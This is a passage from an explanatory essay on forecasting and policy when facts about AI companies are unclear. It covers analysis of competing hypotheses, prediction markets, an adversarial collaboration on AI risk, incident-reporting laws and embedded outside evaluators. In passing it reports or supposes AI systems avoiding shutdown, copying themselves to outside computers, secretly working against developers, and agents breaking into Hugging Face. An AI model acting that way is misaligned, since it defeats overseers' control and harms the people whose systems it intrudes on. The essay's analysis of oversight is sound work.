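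Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would help little in the case of the head of safety. Applied strictly, it ranks explanations by counting the evidence inconsistent with each, and both the silence and the departures are consistent with all three. The method also has no step for base rates.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of information such as the language he spoke. They knew how common each piece was in each tribe and how large each tribe was. By Bayes' rule, the man most probably belonged to the Conda tribe (46 percent).

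Only nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH correctly chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose choice the researchers could score. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group. ACH made analysts more thorough. More of them identified all the relevant evidence (23 against 17) and considered how well each piece distinguished between the tribes (20 against eight). But only three used the base rates, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts.

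Base rates were essential in this task. The published probabilities imply that the evidence alone fitted a small tribe called the Acanda about as well as it fitted the Conda, but the Conda were six times as numerous. Someone who judges an explanation for a resignation only by how well it fits the evidence is ignoring base rates, because a dramatic explanation can fit perfectly even when the kind of event it describes is rare.

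These analysts had worked in the job for an average of 14 months, and only five of the 25 followed ACH's rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Defenders of ACH could point to this inexperience and misapplication, but following the rule would not have supplied the missing base rates. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) later tested 227 people using sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real life, and found that ACH did not make their probabilities any more coherent.

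An easier remedy worked better than ACH. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) took the probabilities that the same 50 analysts had given for the four tribes. Many analysts' probabilities did not add up to 100 percent, so the researchers adjusted each set until it did, and then averaged across analysts. These two steps cut the average error by 61 percent. Before the adjustment, the analysts who had used ACH were slightly less accurate than the others, but this comparison comes from the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a second failure of ACH.

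Averaging forecasts works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. It can't remove a mistake that everybody makes, such as the one safety advocates and their critics shared about why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. Forecasters should therefore write down their estimates separately, before they read each other's estimates or those of the same commentator.

### Keeping a dated record

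Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they saw it coming. In the early 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of US president Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. If students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that intelligence isn't enough to overcome it.

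Suppose the head of safety reveals a year after resigning that the reason was safety. The forecaster had put this at 20 percent after two weeks of silence, but could easily misremember having been suspicious from the start. The forecaster would then learn nothing from the surprise, and might trust the next hunch too much. Hindsight also makes a board member who thought the resignation was routine look foolish, though that may have been a good judgment on the evidence available in those two weeks.

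Forecasters should write down the facts, the date and their probabilities at the time, for example: "March 3. Head of safety leaves. Company statement gives no reason. Career move 60%, safety dispute 25%, conflict 15%." They should record any interpretation separately so that a later reader doesn't count it as another fact, which would be double updating. Written probabilities also spare forecasters from relying on memory, which drifts. The outcome may still feel obvious in hindsight, so they should also note what seemed to point the other way.

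### Asking questions that someone can settle

A forecaster may never learn why a company's head of safety left. It is more useful to forecast whether an observable event will happen by a certain date, provided that the event is more likely under some explanations for the departure than under others.

A forecaster could ask whether the former head of safety will publicly criticize the company's safety practices within six months. The forecaster might put the chance at 2 percent if the departure was a career move, 40 percent if it followed a safety dispute and 15 percent if it followed a conflict with management. Criticism would then raise the probability of a safety dispute from 49 to 82 percent, and six months without criticism would lower it to 39 percent. Asking whether the company will say that it takes safety seriously would be useless, because it almost certainly will, whatever the reason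 for the departure.

Writers on AI often make claims that are hard to score. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 claim by Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the first half of 2026, so the claim looks weak. But Zitron could reply that a company can be dying while it is still growing. A prediction that Meta's revenue would fall by 2026 would have been clearly wrong.

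The same difficulty limits prediction markets. A market on an election works because everyone will agree on who won. In a market on a motive, such as those on why Altman was removed, traders have to bet on what the market's judge will decide, and the person whose motive is in question may have had several or not fully understood them.

Even a fair judge can rule only on the evidence that comes out. Suppose there is a 49 percent chance that a company's head of safety left because of a safety dispute. If so, there is a 30 percent chance that convincing evidence appears before the market closes, and if not, there is still a 5 percent chance that misleading evidence persuades the judge. A contract that pays a dollar if the judge finds that there was a safety dispute, and nothing otherwise, is then worth 0.49 × 0.30 + 0.51 × 0.05, or about 17 cents. Someone who reads that price as the probability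 of a safety dispute will think it is 17 percent when it is 49. A market on whether the former head of safety will criticize the company publicly is less interesting, but its price can be read as roughly the probability that this will happen.

### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

These methods help people who disagree about one event, but it's less clear that they help people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to address this second kind of disagreement. The institute used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to explain each other's views fairly and to say what would change their own.

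The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other group. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

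At the start of the debate, the median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. This small change was partly due to events outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI.

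Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the two groups still disagreed, since in a survey afterwards each could summarize most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summaries left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics started from the opposite assumption, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. People with such different defaults can understand all of each other's other arguments and still disagree by a factor of 100.

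The groups also proposed about 250 events that might change their minds by 2030. The researchers turned the best into precise questions and asked participants how likely each event was and what they would think if it happened. The table gives the median answers for five of these events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
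|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution for aligning AI | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

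One of the best questions for bringing the two sides together was what evaluators, such as the research group METR, would find by 2030. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would raise their estimate tenfold, though only from 0.1 to 1 percent. If evaluators found nothing, the concerned group's estimate would fall by just a few points. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

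Consistent people can't expect their estimates to rise on average, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can see at most a one in ten chance of soon putting it above 1 percent. Very confident people must therefore expect most news to barely change their estimates. We can judge how open-minded they are by how much they would change their estimates if unlikely news came.

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The safety researchers' opinions would not move the median skeptic at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group will respond slowly to new evidence.

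Priors could also affect how participants understood the questions. When asked what they would think if an AI resisted shutdown, a worried participant might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a trivial incident that technically met the definition. One participant complained that the answer to a question depended so heavily on who judged it that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". Careful wording can reduce this problem, but people who disagree about AI may also need to agree on a judge.

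The two groups were closer on the distant future. The skeptics saw a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88 percent chance. The skeptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, which forecasters can begin to check.

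### Checking priors against AI's progress

One reader of the institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. This is persuasive only if their records, mostly in geopolitics, carry over to AI. They haven't so far on the speed of AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

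In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18.

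Todd predicted faster progress than most people did but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 made the largest error. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026.

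People can also expect AI to progress faster than it does. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo helped write, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to around 75 percent. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

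Todd's misses are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen small, independent ones. Forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last. It did, so nearly every forecast based on the older, slower trend turned out too low. The same forecasters could guess too high if progress slows.

Still, the scores should change some priors. Someone who dismissed a researcher's warning in 2025 because they believed AI was decades away from serious mathematics should reconsider the warning, since that belief has proved false. Someone who dismissed it because they expected powerful AI to be easy to control has learned much less from these results. In the 2023 study, the skeptics said that if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030, their estimate of the danger would stay almost unchanged, at 0.12 percent, and the concerned group said theirs would fall slightly.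 The answers to most of the study's questions will be known in 2030 and will show which group better understood where AI was going in the 2020s, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far anyone should then trust that group's views about 2100.

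## How policymakers can decide before the facts are known

Officials may have only weeks to decide whether to inspect an AI company, restrict it or leave it alone, while their advisers still disagree about what happened there. The advisers can often agree on what to do anyway, because a precaution with few downsides can make sense even to someone who thinks it probably isn't needed.

### A threshold for acting

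Suppose an action costs C whether or not anything is wrong, and averts a loss of L if the harmful explanation of an event is true. If p is the probability of that explanation, acting averts an average loss of p × L. It is therefore worth the cost when:

p > C / L

Suppose an AI company delays a model without saying why. The harmful explanation is that its safeguards have failed, which would cause a loss of 20 units if nobody stepped in. An inspection that would catch the problem in time costs 1 unit, so it is worth doing if the probability of failed safeguards is above 1/20, or 5 percent. Halting the company's work would also prevent the loss, but it costs 15 units, so it is worth doing only if that probability is above 75 percent.

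One official puts the probability at 10 percent and another at 60 percent. Both estimates are above the 5 percent threshold for the inspection and below the 75 percent threshold for the halt, so both officials should support the inspection and neither should support the halt. Their disagreement matters only for measures that cost between 2 and 12 units, such as a restriction that costs 6 and has a threshold of 30 percent. Before arguing about what happened at the company, officials can check whether any measure they are considering falls in that range.

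L includes only the loss that the action would avert. If inspectors would miss the problem half the time, the inspection averts 10 units on average and its threshold rises to 10 percent, so the first official is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

### What the rule leaves out

People with different priors on danger may disagree about how large the loss would be as well as how likely it is. An official who thinks failed safeguards could lead to human extinction might put the loss at 2,000 units. If a halt would avert all of it, the threshold for halting falls to a probability of 0.75 percent, so almost any rumor would justify a halt. An official who expects nothing worse than an embarrassing product might put the loss at 5 units and would reject the inspection unless the probability was above 20 percent.

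Very large losses are a reason to look harder at what a halt would achieve. If other companies continued their work, halting one might avert only 1 percent of the 2,000 units, or 20 units, which would put the threshold back at 75 percent. A halt can also cause large losses of its own, for example if it lets a less careful company take the lead.

The formula also treats the decision as final, although officials can undo some steps more easily than others. They can lift a pause, but nobody can recall a model once a company has published its weights (the numbers that make up the model). When better evidence is coming, a temporary step may be the best choice. A pause that lasts only until inspectors report might cause a loss of 3 units instead of 15, which lowers its threshold to 15 percent. But customers who leave during a pause may not come back, and governments don't always give up emergency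 powers.

Companies will also adapt to whatever officials do. If every unexplained resignation leads to an inspection, a company has a reason to pay people to stay or to leave quietly. Resignations would then become rarer and less informative. Officials therefore need sources of evidence that companies can't easily suppress.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

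The company decides first whether an event meets the definition, which is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If AI agents broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public will get an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027.

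SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. This provision would probably have done little to protect Jacob Coxon, because he worked on training models, made a general forecast and addressed the public.

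The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these providers, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the act.

The size of the penalty for hiding an incident affects whether a company reports it. Suppose regulators have a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden incident. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is at most $100,000, which may be less than the cost of the bad publicity from reporting. EU fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, so the expected fine would be up to $150 million.

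Members of Congress had proposed national rules well before the reaction to Coxon's posts. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect people who report substantial dangers from AI, even where no law has been broken, and to stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy.

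Whistleblower protection can reveal things a company has chosen not to report, but only if someone knows about them and is willing to speak. Even with protection, an employee may fear that other companies won't hire someone who reported a previous employer. And a confidential report to a regulator doesn't make an event less ambiguous to anyone else.

### Powers to compel documents

Ilya Sutskever testified under oath about Sam Altman's removal because Elon Musk's lawyers could compel him to, but the public heard the testimony long after the dispute was over. Officials can sometimes move faster. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and the US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024, it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies to answer questions about their investments and partnerships.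 Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

Documents written before a dispute are especially useful because the people who wrote them weren't yet defending themselves. But a company can contest a demand for documents in court or claim that its lawyers' advice is privileged. In Congress, the majority party usually controls whether a committee can issue a subpoena. Officials also have to know roughly what to ask for, and even if a company complies fully, the documents won't show what people only said aloud.

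### Outside evaluators

An evaluator working inside a company can look for problems that nobody has reported. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had few such opportunities in its early work with GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR worked under nondisclosure agreements with no right to share its findings, and that people shouldn't regard this work as an audit.

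Tests of a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the one that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The team's six members get company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's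 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

METR published an assessment three weeks later, based on work that had begun in August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data over eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

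Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is plausible, since rivals would want to know how a company speeds up its research. Bot Mutiny also notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders would have learned a lot from that check about how seriously Anthropic takes safety.

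Altman had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited task. Apollo is testing whether models might secretly work against their developers, while METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, looked a lot like contract work.

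*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

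| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a six-week pilot |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, records and staff for each task |
| Control over publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
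| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information |
| Telling the public about limits | METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce can do the same |

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible if a finding would help hackers, but a long one could leave officials without the finding when they have to decide.

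Conversations with staff are another weak point. Under its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

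Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators the better access of the two, but the heavy redactions in November show that the public may still not see the evidence. Both companies volunteered, so either could presumably end its program. The evaluators' right to describe what they couldn't see or publish is still valuable, because it lets readers of a redacted assessment know that something is missing. OpenAI's old exit agreements were secret, so the public had no such notice.

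### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials who disagree about an event after it happens might have agreed beforehand on how to respond to it. A trigger specifies in advance an observable event, the response that will follow, and who decides whether the event has occurred. For example, if two senior safety staff leave a company within 90 days, an outside evaluator could have a month to interview them and their colleagues, without anyone first having to decide why they left.

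The threshold rule shows how many false alarms are acceptable from such a trigger. If an inspection costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 20, it is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 20 is real. A trigger for a halt has to be much more reliable. An event must have a likelihood ratio of 27 to move the official at 10 percent up to the 75 percent threshold, but a ratio of only 2 to move the official at 60 percent. Two resignations wouldn't come close to 27, but an evaluator's confirmation that a model had copied itself to an outside computer might exceed it.

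AI companies have made commitments of this kind and found them hard to keep. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that companies should honor their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He accepted that a company may sometimes loosen a rule, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so while an event is pending.

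Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgment. Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

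When an estimate is this close to the threshold, whoever does the measuring effectively makes the decision. A better trigger would specify the measure, assign the calculation to someone outside the company and state how to treat uncertainty. For instance, it could require a response whenever there is at least a 25 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. The company then couldn't avoid the response by choosing the most convenient estimate.

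### Could these measures backfire?

Disclosing more evidence can give people more to misinterpret. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. If people tend to remember their interpretations as facts, publishing such evidence could increase their disagreement.

Officials can reduce this problem by asking every company for the same information on the same dates. Suppose one company reports 12 incidents in 40 million tasks completed by its agents, and another reports three in 5 million. The first company has more incidents but half the rate. It might also be better at noticing incidents, so the reports should describe how each company looks for them. A determined critic could still quote only the 12, but other readers could check it against the rest of the report.

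Withholding the evidence would also make outsiders depend on someone else's judgment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, so was also asking outsiders to check METR.

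They have some reason to. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from the company, though METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

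METR has described how such relationships affect its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR wrote that it had let companies withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

But METR does criticize the companies it depends on. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, citing other evidence. This shows that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic over its reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of what METR would do if it thought Anthropic should stop.

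Evaluators and companies can also share a view of AI. If both already think AI is dangerous, METR might overstate a danger, whereas friendship might lead it to understate one. Officials could address both problems by including an evaluator who doubts that AI is especially dangerous, and by choosing and paying evaluators themselves. Publishing the evidence would also help, but companies have a right to redact some of it, so a government body could read the unredacted version. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is a step in this direction, although the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

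A law written after one alarming episode may fit only that episode, so lawmakers can test a proposal on other cases before passing it. A duty to report incidents might have revealed the Hugging Face break-in sooner, but it would not have revealed why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Power to demand documents would have helped with the dismissal but less with Coxon's resignation, because Coxon's main claim was a forecast. Stronger whistleblower protection might have helped in more than one case. Employees leaving OpenAI in 2024 could have spoken with less to lose, and in 2023 the directors might have felt able to explain the dismissal without exposing Mira Murati as a source.

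Legislatures often act only when the public is alarmed, so those that wait for a calmer moment may not act at all. While the public is still alarmed, lawmakers can pass the measures that would have helped in several past cases, and have any other measures expire on a set date unless renewed.
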